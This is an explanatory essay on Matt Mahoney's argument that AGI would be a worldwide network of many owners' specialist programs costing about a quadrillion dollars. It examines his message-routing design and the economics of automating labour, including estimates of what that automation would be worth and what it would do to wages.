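# Must an economically valuable AGI be a global system built on a smarter internet, and what would it cost?

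## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the work that people do for pay, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Some researchers instead define AGI by its likeness to the human mind, and others by particular tests. The economic definition is the natural one for an argument about money, and Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, had it in mind when he proposed a design for a globally distributed AI in 2008. His goal was to do people's jobs for less than people charge, not to duplicate a brain.

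Mahoney's position, as it developed over the next few years, has three parts:

1. AGI is worth as much as the labour it replaces, which is an enormous amount.
2. It will emerge as worldwide infrastructure, a great many specialised programs with different owners exchanging messages over an improved internet, and not as one laboratory's product.
3. Its cost is of the same enormous order as its value, about $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars, or 10^15), so a small project that sets out to build it will fail.

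Others in the field had smaller budgets in mind. Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project, asked in 2010 whether really fast progress would take a full "AGI Manhattan Project" or something smaller. When he posted the question on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, he had almost lined up funding for a handful of people for two years.

### A background in prediction

In *The Future of AI*, a short retrospective essay, Mahoney (2025) says he started in 1999, when he first proposed that a machine needs only text prediction to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation. Compression programs also work by predicting what comes next in a file, using few bits for likely continuations and many for unlikely ones. If the program gives probability p to the letter that follows, that letter takes up about log2(1/p) bits, so a letter rated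 at 1 in 2 takes one bit and a letter rated at 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Better predictions make the compressed file smaller, so its size measures how well the program predicts text.

Guessing the next word well in a sentence about chemistry takes knowledge of chemistry as well as spelling. Mahoney (2009) argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal compression of text would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. In 2000 he had begun PAQ, a series of open-source compressors built on neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from adjustable numbers tuned on data). PAQ drew attention when it won the Calgary compression challenge in 2004. In 2006 he set up the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which ranks programs by how far they can shrink a gigabyte of text.

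Today's large language models also learn by predicting text, so Mahoney was right early about something important. That is a good reason to take him seriously on what machines can learn from text, but a weaker reason to trust him on who will own the machines or what they will cost.

### Models, training and use

A language model is a very large text predictor. It makes predictions through a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next fragment (a word or a piece of one) with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of fragments, the guesses are good. The whole computation is called a training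 run. Developers then usually add further rounds of training in which the model attempts tasks and a score, rather than the next fragment, guides the adjustments.

Inference means running the trained model to do work. The parameters no longer change, and the cost is roughly proportional to the amount of work.

The computation needed to train or run a model is measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. In a simple design, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations for every fragment it writes. Training takes about three times as many per fragment, because calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes more operations than predicting the fragment. Training on ten trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^24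 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 190 years to do this, while ten thousand of them at full speed would need a week. Training runs therefore happen in data centres, and what somebody can build depends heavily on how many chips they can buy or rent.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access, while others publish them. A model with published parameters is called an open-weight model, and anyone with the hardware can run it without paying for the training. According to *The biggest bet in history*, a 2026 forum post about AI companies' finances, open-weight models sell for a twentieth of the frontier price, and customers who can wait eight months get almost the same product.

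An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools or other systems. The model's output triggers an action, such as a web search or a test of some code, and the result goes back into the model as new text. This loop repeats until the task is finished. Most jobs consist of many-step tasks, so an agent is closer to what an employer would buy than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

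### Value, form and cost

None of the three parts of Mahoney's position follows from the others, though they tend to appear together and are easy to accept or reject as a whole.

Tamay Besiroglu, the founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, estimated the size of the market by adding up all wages worldwide. The total was about $60 trillion a year, Slashdot reported in April 2025. Such a figure limits what people would rationally pay for AGI, but it doesn't determine what AGI costs to build. A pair of reading glasses, for example, can save a career and costs a few dollars. *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), a newspaper article on the financing of the AI boom, gives an estimate of $2.9 trillion for data centres and describes AGI, with its prospect of profitable work without the cost of human labour, as a keystone of the financial promise. That prospect explains why investors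 are willing to spend trillions, but it doesn't show that AGI costs trillions to build.

The most a private builder could earn from AGI is less than it seems. *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, a commentary on AI's economics, makes the standard argument that if several firms reach AGI at about the same time, competition will push the price close to the cost of running the systems, and the gain will go to users. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* likewise argues that heads of AI laboratories and their investors commonly make the mistake of thinking the first laboratory to reach AGI would capture something like the whole white-collar wage bill. If both are right, the company that builds AGI could earn far less from it than the tens of trillions a year it could be worth to the world.

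If something worth $60 trillion a year were available for a few million, somebody would presumably have bought it by now. The lack of a buyer suggests only that nobody knew a cheap way to build it with the hardware and ideas of the time. Hardware gets cheaper and ideas accumulate, so a price that was out of reach in 2008 may not remain so. Mahoney has acknowledged that his evidence does not rule out less expensive routes.

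A system's cost also doesn't determine its form, including how many owners it has. Railways and power grids cost fortunes, yet single companies or governments have owned entire national networks. No company could put down a quadrillion dollars in advance, so at that price the money would have to come from a very large part of humanity. Those people could contribute as customers, without owning any of the system, by paying one supplier year after year while it builds more.

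A worldwide market is also different from a worldwide system. A company can train a model in one building and sell the model's work on every continent over the ordinary internet. For Mahoney's forecast to come true, many owners have to share in making the intelligence, and the ability of the whole has to come from their specialised parts working together.

The system's cost can't be inferred from its form either. In a 2011 discussion of the protocol (the rules by which computers in his network would exchange messages), Mahoney called the software for it "a tiny but influential effort" next to the cost of the human knowledge and computing that AGI needs. He compared it to the first versions of the web's standards, which he said took one person six weeks. So he did not consider small projects useless, since a small team could write the network's rules even if it could never afford the knowledge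 and computing to fill it.

Mahoney was recommending as well as predicting the form AGI would take. In the same discussion, he said that a few large companies should not control which parts of the internet people see, and complained that search engines were heading the wrong way because small players could not keep up with large ones. By 2025 he was worried about a few billionaires controlling everything and thought it was too late to stop them. Someone can agree with these complaints and still doubt the global-system claim, which is a prediction that valuable AGI will be a worldwide network of many owners' systems on an improved internet.

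### One system, or several billion

Designing a vaccine and vaccinating everyone on Earth are separate expenses. Research, failed candidates and trials are a one-time cost, while the cost of factories, refrigerators and nurses rises with the number of people vaccinated. Someone who said a vaccine costs $50 billion could mean either expense, and a small laboratory would need to know which before deciding whether to start work.

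AGI has the same two costs. The first-system cost is what it takes to develop one system with the required ability, including the research and the experiments that fail. The economy-wide cost is what it takes to build and run enough capacity to do the world's paid work. As a rough formula,

total cost = F + N × c

where F is the first-system cost, N is the number of workers' worth of capacity, and c is the cost of building and running each one. Mahoney's quadrillion is an estimate of the total. He has said so himself, in a caveat that is easy to miss: the figure covers "several billion human level intelligences, not just one human level AGI". Divide it among five billion and the share of each is $200,000. That is no estimate of F, which all the copies would have in common. But it does mean that a quadrillion-dollar total is compatible with nearly any first-system cost, from a few million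 dollars to hundreds of trillions.

Other writers have made much the same distinction. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) lists one milestone for a system that could work as an above-average employee in many industries (counting only remote jobs, to exclude robotics) and another for large-scale deployment that would replace or transform the work of a large fraction of people. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) separates the computing needed to run a human-level AGI from the computing needed to train it. It gives a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, a single high-end retail machine of the day would be enough to run one, though it warns that this guess might well change. If the guess is right, c is small, at least for desk work. But N is in the billions, and the chips and robotic parts that replace workers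 are capital that somebody has to build, as AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out.

The two costs also pose different obstacles for a small project. It must pay F before it has anything to sell, but it can pay the rest in instalments, because a copy that earns more than it costs to run helps pay for the next one. A team that could afford F would then need customers and patience, or a larger company willing to buy it out, rather than a quadrillion dollars upfront.

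The vaccine comparison has a weakness, which Mahoney would point out. Unlike doses of a vaccine, jobs differ from one another, and much of what a worker knows isn't written down. Most of the $1 quadrillion is the cost of collecting that knowledge from people one by one, as fast as they can speak or type. Much of the disagreement over the figure is about whether this is necessary. If it is, copying a capable system supplies only part of a workforce, and each new kind of job adds expense. If a general system can learn a job as a new employee does, or learn most of it from existing records, the expense is much smaller.

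It therefore matters which cost a piece of evidence is about. In December 2025 Mahoney suggested that the high cost of automating labour might by then be obvious, since three years of AI had not noticeably affected the job market. That lack of effect is evidence about deployment. It could mean that the capacity is expensive, that employers are slow to adopt it, or that the systems still lacked some necessary ability, so we can't use it to estimate F.

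### What would count as evidence

We can judge the value part of the claim by what employers pay. If they pay AI suppliers nearly as much as they save in wages, the wage bill is a fair measure of what AGI is worth to its owners. If prices fall towards running costs while the work still gets done, the value to society is real, but the wage bill is the wrong measure for an investor. If systems do very well on tests but employers keep hiring people for the same tasks, either the value part of the claim is doubtful or the systems are not yet AGI in the economic sense.

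The strongest evidence for the global-system claim would be a network of independently owned specialist AI systems that did paid work better than any single company's model, on an internet with new ways to find the right specialist and judge whether to trust it. Training a leading model on computers owned by many different people would also support the claim. The claim would be weaker if one laboratory's general-purpose model beat the specialists at most jobs and reached its customers through the existing internet. Mixed outcomes would be hard to judge. For example, thousands of agents with different owners might cooperate across the world while all renting the same two or three models.

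AGI could be "out of reach of modest budgets" without costing "about $1 quadrillion". Even the $2.9 trillion going into data centres is only about 0.3% of a quadrillion. If the first AGI costs $1 trillion to develop, small projects had no chance of building it, but Mahoney's figure was still a thousand times too high for a first system, though it might be right for the whole economy. One small project's failure proves little, since its design may have been wrong. A success would prove much more, provided that the team did not get its key ingredients free from somebody who had spent billions. A cheap model that matches last year's expensive one shows that it is cheap to follow earlier work, but not how much the first system must cost.

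## Mahoney's design for an AI spread across the internet

The idea of building a mind out of many people's programs is older than Mahoney's proposal. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler compared ecosystems and markets as models for a large population of interacting programs. Species in nature interact mostly by eating one another, whereas most interactions in an economy are trades that benefit both sides. Miller and Drexler argued that a system of programs meant to solve problems together should encourage the cooperative use of specialised knowledge, which markets do better than food webs.

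In *Distributing a Mind on the Internet*, the computer scientist Mark Humphrys (2001) started from the possibility that AI is too big a project for any single laboratory. He expected researchers would never agree on how to divide the work, so he wanted a scheme that could tolerate overlap and conflict. In his "World-Wide-Mind", each laboratory would keep its program on its own server and let anyone on the internet use it as a component. Suppose a simulated animal has one mind that looks for food and another, from a different laboratory, that avoids predators. Each proposes an action and estimates how much worse the other's proposal would be. If the food mind rates its own action at 5 and the other at 4, its estimated loss is 1. If the predator mind rates its own action at 9 and the other at 2, its estimated loss is 7. A third server compares the losses and chooses the predator mind's action,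 so the animal runs away.

Nobody would have to understand the whole network. In a longer draft, *The World-Wide-Mind* (2001), Humphrys compared the network to a national economy, where someone understands each part but no one can understand the whole.

Ben Goertzel's essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), about the collapse of his company Webmind, described a "global brain", a superhuman intelligence that would emerge from the world's computers and communication networks. He didn't think any one person could create it, but he thought somebody could seed it with a program that read everything on the internet, understood much of it and posted new information in return. Webmind planned to write that program and fund the work by selling software that predicted financial markets from the news. The program took longer than Goertzel had projected, the market software sold slowly,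 and the company closed in April 2001.

Humphrys thought that talk of the internet waking up rested on vague analogies with the brain. He wanted a network of AI programs rather than a network of pages and links. Mahoney's design is closer to Humphrys's than to Goertzel's, but it adds a market that determines which programs people use.

### How a message travels

Mahoney's 2008 paper, *A Proposed Design for Distributed Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a protocol he called competitive message routing. Restating the plan on a mailing list in July 2011, he said it would look to users like an email or chat program without a "to" box. Whatever you wrote would enter a global public pool and go to anyone interested, human or machine. You would receive messages from the pool, ranked by their estimated relevance, based on your earlier posts.

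Suppose a gardener asks about brown rings on tomato leaves. Her computer is one of the network's peers (computers that exchange messages directly, with no central server). It adds the time and a digital signature to her question. The signature is a number calculated from the message and a secret key, and anyone can check it against the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't prove that the holder is honest or well informed, but it lets other peers keep a record of what the holder has sent.

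Her peer then chooses where to send the question by comparing it with the earlier messages it has stored from each neighbour. One neighbour mostly sends messages about football and another about gardening, so the question goes to the second, which repeats the comparison with its own neighbours. After a few steps the question reaches a specialist in plant diseases, which might be a program that matches symptoms to fungi or a retired agronomist reading messages at home. The answer goes into the pool as another signed message and reaches the gardener because her question showed what she was interested in.

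A peer discards any message that it already has or that lists the peer as an earlier sender. Otherwise two peers could pass the same question back and forth forever. Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, took a similar precaution. *Adaptive Routing in Distributed Decentralized Systems* explains that each message carried a unique number, and every computer kept a list of the numbers it had seen recently. Mahoney pointed out that such rules prevent loops only if all peers follow them. He expected a hostile network, so peers would also have to decide whose messages to accept. For this he relied on chains of reputation, in which you can trust Y because X, whom you already trust, vouches for Y.

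The messages would be in natural language, and later in pictures and video. Humphrys had thought it was probably too early to define a common language for programs that reason with symbols, so he began with numeric weights. Mahoney's design avoids this problem because people already have common languages, and a program that uses one can consult a human expert as easily as another program. The drawback is that every specialist program has to handle ordinary language, however narrow its subject. That was difficult at the time, and in a later summary of his research Mahoney rated even the top text predictors on his benchmark at roughly the level of a toddler.

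### Thirty rounds and ten terabytes

The crudest way to reach the right expert is to send the message to every peer. Mahoney noted that if each peer sent two copies to peers picked at random, the time to reach the whole network would grow with the logarithm of its size. The message reaches two peers in the first round, up to four more in the second, and up to 2^k more in round k. A billion is about 2^30, so reaching a billion peers takes at least about 30 rounds, or three seconds at a tenth of a second per round.

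If every peer forwards two copies of a message once and then stops, about a fifth of the network never receives it, because the random choices of recipient overlap. Suppose a fraction x of the peers receives the message. Those peers send an average of 2x copies per member of the network, so the chance that a given peer receives none is about e^(−2x). Then x = 1 − e^(−2x), which gives x ≈ 0.8. To reach practically all of a billion peers, each would have to send about twenty copies, or keep sending for longer.

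Speed is therefore no great problem, but volume is. If each of the billion peers posts ten messages a day of one kilobyte each (about 170 words), the day's messages come to

10^9 × 10 × 10^3 bytes = 10^13 bytes,

or 10 terabytes, all of which every peer must receive. That takes a connection running at more than 900 megabits per second, day and night, before counting duplicates. Discarding duplicates saves the cost of forwarding them again, but by then they have already used up the connection. For comparison, in December 2007 John (2007), a member of an AGI mailing list, passed on the news that some American cable customers might get 100 megabits per second the following year.

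So the peers have to specialise. If each message goes to 1,000 well-chosen peers instead of a billion, the average peer receives 10,000 messages a day, or 10 megabytes. Relaying messages adds to this, but the total is still far less than if every peer received everything. Mahoney argued, without these figures, that copying everything to everyone would work while the network was small, but that the peers would have to divide up the topics as it grew.

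### Finding the expert

Everything now depends on choosing the 1,000 peers well. Mahoney proposed to do it by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one message helps to predict another. If H is the number of bits needed to describe something, the mutual information of X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

A compression program gives a rough estimate of how much information two messages share. If they compress to 300 and 400 bytes separately, but to 600 bytes together, they have about 100 bytes in common. Two messages about tomato blight will usually share more information than a message about blight and a message about football.

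Mahoney called this an AI problem and left the solution open. The best method might be text compression, OpenCog, or something else, and the market would determine which. His plan therefore specifies a system for carrying messages and leaves competitors to supply most of the intelligence, including what is needed to route those messages.

Mahoney did have evidence that an index could work without a centre. For a master's thesis, he tested one spread over a decentralised network of unreliable computers (Mahoney, 1998). Items can be thought of as points in space, with similar items near one another and links between them. A search moves from item to item, always to the linked one closest to its target, so it gets stuck if it reaches an item with no link to a closer one. Mahoney's system used random searches to find these dead ends and added links to get past them. It also added links to get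 around congestion and broken hardware.

For n items, he found that total storage grew as n log n, the work of a query as log n × (log log n)², and the work of an update as (log n)² × (log log n)². If the index grows from a million items to a billion, a query therefore takes about twice as much work and an update about three times as much. This growth is comparable to that of the Domain Name System, the distributed directory that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and better than that of the web search engines of the day. The result holds only if the number of dimensions in the space stays fixed or grows no faster than log n. Real questions may not meet this condition. For example, a question about blight on a rented allotment could be close to plant pathology in some respects and to property law in others.

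In his later summary, Mahoney cited the simulations as evidence for his estimate of what automating all labour would cost. They are much better evidence about the form an AGI could take. An index that stays fast as it grows makes a network of many specialists feasible, whether each specialist costs a hundred dollars or a million.

Before Mahoney's 2008 proposal, Danzig, Li and Obraczka had described a prototype in *Distributed Indexing of Autonomous Internet Services* in which databases called brokers indexed their own contents and one another's. At about the same time as the proposal, Menczer, Wu and Akavipat's *Intelligent Peer Networks for Collaborative Web Search* described a search network whose peers used the queries and results they exchanged to learn what information other peers had and how far to trust them.

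But an index can scale well and still return the wrong things. In *The use of rare key indexing for distributed web search*, Tinselboer tested rare key indexing on a realistic collection of websites. It scaled as hoped, but it scored at most 7.5% on retrieval quality, where an earlier project had reported between 83% and 97%. Tinselboer concluded that the method was a poor choice for searching the web. Mahoney's method is different, so this doesn't refute him. It does show why his growth rates aren't enough to judge his design, since they measure the work of a search and not how often the search finds somebody who can help.

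### Why information has negative value

Mahoney also held that the average piece of information has negative value. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who questioned him about the design in July 2011, was puzzled about why peers would then pass information to one another rather than delete it.

Mahoney replied that the negative value is only an average, and that it is much larger for people than for machines because human time costs so much more than storage. The one-kilobyte message takes about 40 seconds to read, which costs 20 cents at $18 an hour. Storing it on a disk priced at $20 per terabyte costs about two millionths of a cent. If the message is worth $100 to one person in 10,000 and nothing to the rest, sending it to people at random brings an average benefit of one cent, so each delivery loses 19 cents. Better routing can make the same message worth sending. If it raises the odds to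 one in 100, the average benefit is a dollar and each delivery gains 80 cents.

This is why Mahoney expected routing to become a business. A peer that relays messages already has to rank them to decide which to keep, pass on or drop, and its owner can charge senders for a higher rank. At first nobody would pay, because nobody would care about an unknown peer's rankings. The owner would therefore start by ranking messages well for free, hoping that others would come to rely on the results and that senders would then pay for a high rank.

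Peers that accept paid placements have the same conflict of interest as search engines, since every paid placement pushes down something the user would have preferred. Reputation limits the abuse if users can tell that the rankings have become worse and can easily move to another peer. Moving is harder when the old peer can judge a user's interests from years of messages and the new one has none, though messages are public under Mahoney's protocol, so a new peer could in principle collect them.

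Reputation is also open to fraud. A signature can prove that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different people, so one person could run thousands of peers that all recommend each other. Bittensor, a later project to build a peer-to-peer market in machine intelligence, has a similar system in which peers rank their neighbours and the highly ranked earn money. Its designers concede that plain peer ranking does not resist collusion, and they propose a payment rule that is supposed to withstand colluders holding up to half of the network's weight. Even if the rule works as intended, it does not protect the network from anyone who acquires more than half.

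### Demski's other questions

Demski also asked what the network would add to the existing internet. Mahoney answered that people should be able to tell the computer what they want without having to remember which website, application or file to use. He also wanted sites to introduce people with common interests, and updated pages to be findable without waiting for a search engine to index them. Demski objected that users would still have to decide where to send a message, and that social networks already had a strong incentive to match people up. Mahoney largely agreed, saying that some choice was unavoidable and that Facebook's news feed already did some of what he wanted.

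Mahoney was right that people wanted to type a request in plain words without knowing where the answer would come from, and chat assistants now let them do this. But each assistant is usually one company's product, delivered over the ordinary internet, so this convenience did not require his network.

Demski also asked whether large companies would simply run the biggest relays. This question was harder because limiting their power was one of the main purposes of the design. Mahoney answered that content on the internet was already distributed and only the index was centralised. Search companies won because they could store more of the web and update their copies faster. He argued that they would lose those advantages if every message were available to every peer, and each part of the index covered one topic and pointed to others that covered similar ones. Large companies would still benefit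 from a better reputation, but small players could join just as anyone can start a website or a blog.

The comparison with blogs is weak because in 2011 it was already easy to publish a blog but hard to get it found. Mahoney's network would make data easier to access but leave the other barriers in place. A peer with a good reputation gets more traffic and therefore more fees, which pay for better ranking programs that improve its reputation further.

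How far this goes depends on how much the programs improve with more spending. In Mahoney's compression tests, prediction accuracy grew only with the logarithm of computing time and memory. If that holds generally, each tenfold increase in hardware improves prediction by about the same amount, and a peer with a thousandth of a company's hardware is only three such steps behind. Even a small lead in quality could still draw most users away from small owners, because a user can send a question to the best peer as easily as to the fourth best.

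Demski's remaining objection was that similar posts are not necessarily useful. If he posted something and got back a few similar posts, he would be interested, but hundreds would be a nuisance, and he would rather have the experts' posts. Mahoney called this a good point. He said a peer could store hundreds of similar messages in little space by compressing them, but a person would still have to read them at full length. He pointed to reputation as the way to find reliable sources.

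That deals with repetition and, to some extent, with reliability, but not with usefulness. Measured by shared words and phrases, the best match for the gardener's question is the same question from another gardener. A good answer might share hardly any words with it, naming a fungus she has never heard of and a spray to buy. Mahoney could reply that mutual information depends on the program that estimates it. A program trained on a great many questions and answers would have learned that brown rings on tomato leaves make the name of that fungus more likely, so it would find a strong connection where simple word matching finds none. But then the router would contain a good deal of information about plant diseases and could perhaps answer the question itself. A router good enough to pick the right specialist in every field starts to look like a general-purpose AI, which is a problem for a design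 in which no single peer was supposed to need that much ability.

### The case for many owners

Mahoney argued for spreading ownership partly because nobody would then have to finance the whole system. Anybody with knowledge to sell could add a peer and earn from it, and competition would drive out the bad ones. The chance to earn would also give people a reason to share their knowledge, which he thought was the most expensive ingredient. His other reason was reliability, since messages would reach each expert by several paths and nobody could shut the system down by controlling a few peers. Humphrys had reasoned similarly when he studied artificial minds that keep working after "brain damage", since a broken internet link affects a distributed mind much as an injury affects a brain.

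Reliability is a better argument for spreading out the machines than for spreading out the ownership. One company can run data centres on several continents and survive the loss of any of them. Separate owners protect against some risks that spare data centres don't, such as a bankruptcy or a court order. But small owners are not very dependable. For example, a chat program that Humphrys put online in 1989 was gone by 1990.

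The point about incentives holds only if many people can build specialists worth paying for. Ed Porter, whose message John was answering in December 2007, doubted that home computers on a peer-to-peer network could do the hard part of AGI. He thought a capable system would have to organise huge amounts of knowledge by computing over all of it at once, with every part constantly communicating with the rest. He considered the connections between home computers far too slow for this. John replied that connections were getting faster.

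Porter's objection is weaker against a network of finished specialists, which only need to exchange short messages. The 10 megabytes a day in the example above would have been manageable even in 2007. The objection is much stronger against developing the specialists. Mahoney expected people to develop a large number of narrow programs independently, each made by whoever knew the subject. But a program that gives tax advice and one that diagnoses tomato plants both have to understand what people ask them, and they need a lot of the same common sense. If most of the ability is shared in this way, it makes more sense for somebody to develop it once, at great expense, and rent it to everyone else than for every owner to develop it separately.

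AI has mostly gone in this direction. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI has become more intelligent by using more computing, data and power, so systems have grown and moved into ever larger data centres. It warns that the few organisations able to afford such systems might capture all the economic value they generate, and that concentrated power could be the "default path". If so, Mahoney was right to worry about a few companies, but his remedy relied on small owners being able to compete.

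Some people want AGI to have many owners whether or not the market favours that. The P2P Foundation's *P2P AGI*, a short wiki entry that mentions Mahoney's design, calls the creation and control of AGI by one organisation a dystopian outcome. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, considers decentralised AGI the most likely way to avoid a catastrophe. He admits that somebody could take what the global brain had carefully shaped and use further training to replace its good intentions with selfish ones, but he thinks the weaknesses of central control are much worse.

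Mahoney never wrote the first peer. In July 2011 he still described agreeing on the protocol as the first step and writing the software as a later one. He said the job was small, but the network's first users would have gained very little, because a network with ten members has few experts to consult and no rankings that anyone would pay for. AI agents now exchange messages over the internet, but they use protocols that other people wrote. By December 2025 Mahoney had given up hope of preventing concentrated control.

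## What automating human labour would be worth

In February 2019 Mahoney wrote that the world still paid people $87 trillion a year for work that machines were not smart enough to do, and that this sum was growing by 3–4% a year, as it had for centuries. Automating all of that work would save the money every year from then on, so the value of AGI depends on what those future savings are worth today.

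Investors have a standard formula for this:

V = L / (r − g).

V is the value today, L is the first year's saving (here, the world's annual labour income) and g is the saving's yearly growth rate. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return an investor could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The formula gives the sum of the series L/(1 + r) + L(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + ..., in which each later saving counts for less because the investor waits longer for it. If g is equal to or greater than r, the sum is infinite and the formula does not apply.

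### How much of the world's output is pay

Mahoney's $87 trillion is almost exactly world output in 2018. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts that output at $87.2 trillion and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. But much of that money goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and patents. Workers received 52.4% of it in 2024, according to the International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), which includes the earnings of the self-employed, almost half of the world's workforce. At that share, labour income was about $46 trillion in 2018 and is about $66 trillion in 2026.

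So Mahoney's figure was nearly twice what it should have been. He seems to have made the same substitution in 2008, when he put the cost of human labour at $10,000 a year worldwide and calculated its growth from the growth in output per person.

A factor of two matters less than the choice of r and g. With labour income of $45 trillion, a discount rate r of 7% and growth g of 3%, V is $45 trillion/0.04, or about $1,100 trillion ($1.1 quadrillion). Lowering the discount rate to 5% doubles V. The table shows V under other assumptions that are no less reasonable.

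| Annual labour income | r | g | Years before automation | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 trillion | 7% | 3% | 0 | $1.1 quadrillion |
| $45 trillion | 5% | 3% | 0 | $2.3 quadrillion |
| $66 trillion | 7% | 3% | 0 | $1.7 quadrillion |
| $45 trillion | 7% | 3% | 30 | $0.36 quadrillion |
| $45 trillion | 20% | 3% | 0 | $0.26 quadrillion |

The last two rows are closer to the position of someone deciding in 2019 whether to fund AGI research, because the work would not be automated at once and investors in risky ventures often want a return of 20% or more. Even so, V stays in the hundreds of trillions, so "about a quadrillion" is a fair rough figure for the capitalised value of what the world pays for labour.

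The figures above convert currencies at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, the IMF projects world output of $222.8 trillion for 2026, and labour's share of that is about $117 trillion. Market rates are the better guide to what a company could earn by selling machine labour, because customers would pay in actual currencies. The higher figure is closer to what the work is worth to the people who benefit from it.

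### What a seller could charge

V is the value of the world's wages. AGI would be worth V to its owner only if the machines cost nothing to run and customers kept paying the old wage for the work.

Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year, and a program can do the same work for $5,000 of computing. A company with the only such program could charge just under $60,000. Once a second company has one, competition brings the price down to just above $5,000, and the sellers' revenue falls by more than 90%. The firm then saves nearly $55,000 a year, until its own competitors buy the program too and it has to pass the savings on to its customers through lower prices.

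The bookkeeper has lost $60,000, so most of the saving is a transfer from her to other people. The world as a whole gains only the value of whatever she does next, including any leisure she welcomes, minus the cost of the computing. Total wages are therefore a poor measure of how much new wealth automation would create, although they do show how much money could change hands.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what happens when this occurs in every occupation. It assumes that computers can do all work, that each kind of work takes a fixed amount of computing (including energy and machinery for physical work), and that the supply of computing keeps growing. It calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy is a likely example. Other work, perhaps the arts or hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can grow while the amount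 of it stays the same.

In the long run computers take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. From then on, another worker is worth only as much as the computing that he or she saves. For people in such work,

wage = (price of a unit of computing) × (units needed to replace the worker).

Suppose a chip rents for $20,000 a year. If one chip can do the work of a hundred translators, no translator will earn more than $200 a year by translating. If it takes ten chips to replace a surgeon, a surgeon can still earn up to $200,000. People move to whichever of their skills takes the most computing to copy. Those who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise somebody would automate their work.

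Pay never reaches zero in this model, but it stops growing while the economy keeps growing. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of computing. We can then learn very little from L, because it was the price of work when only people could do it, and that price has changed.

### When other things are scarce

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. In his proof, he imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they would produce as much as they used to by working in the old way. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses everyone where they produce most.

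The proof depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. People in the zone would also need farmland and electricity, and would have to outbid data centres for them. He thinks the resulting harm to workers would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, was much less hopeful. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that low within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He used a textbook formula in which output depends on technology, labour L and capital K (factories, roads and so on):

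output = (technology) × L^a × K^b.

Suppose that a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, and that machines make the supply of labour ten times larger before anyone builds more factories or roads. Output rises to 4.6 times its old level, but the pay for a given amount of work falls to 46% of what it was. Better technology and more capital can push pay back up. Barnett expects them to do so, perhaps for years, but not forever, because invention has physical limits and the supply of land is fixed.

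Barnett accepts that there may still be jobs for humans, but a person can gain from trading with machines and still not earn enough to eat. People sometimes argue that there will always be jobs because humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, but comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from trade.

By Barnett's formula, total payments for labour in the example are also 4.6 times as large as before, because much more work gets done at the lower price. People do a tenth of the work and get a tenth of the money, while the owners of the machines get the rest, about 4.2 times the entire old wage bill. This matters for Mahoney's sum, because it shows that cheaper labour doesn't have to mean that AGI earns less than L in total. It is less clear how much of that money the machines' owners could keep, since people will build more machines if they are cheaper to build.

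### An economy that doubles every year

The formula V = L/(r − g) also assumes that AGI would only do existing work. But the number of machine workers could keep growing past the number of people. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft essay, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, considers what would follow. He assumes that the United States starts with 100 million machine workers and that their number doubles every year. Each is as capable as a person at every task, including physical tasks done through robots.

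According to the essay, doubling the supply of labour each year would raise output by a third each year if labour receives two-thirds of income. That figure is too low, because the usual formula gives a factor of 2^(2/3), an increase of 59%. The effective workforce would take a few years to get close to doubling each year, because it includes about 165 million human workers, whose number stays fixed. Some of the extra output goes into building more capital, and soon the whole economy roughly doubles every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

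Cunningham considers the objection that businesses take decades to adopt new technology. If each year they close only 3.5% of the gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce, a fixed gap would take about 20 years to halve. Output then grows by an unremarkable 3.5% in the first year. But potential output grows 32-fold in five years, which widens the gap so much that closing 3.5% of it each year nearly triples actual output over the same period.

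The estimate of 100 million machine workers is a weaker point. Cunningham counts the chips likely to exist in 2030 and treats each one as a person. Each chip does about 10^15 operations per second, while Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for the human brain. If a machine worker needed that much computing power, the same chips would supply between 100,000 and 10 million workers, and the boom would start years later.

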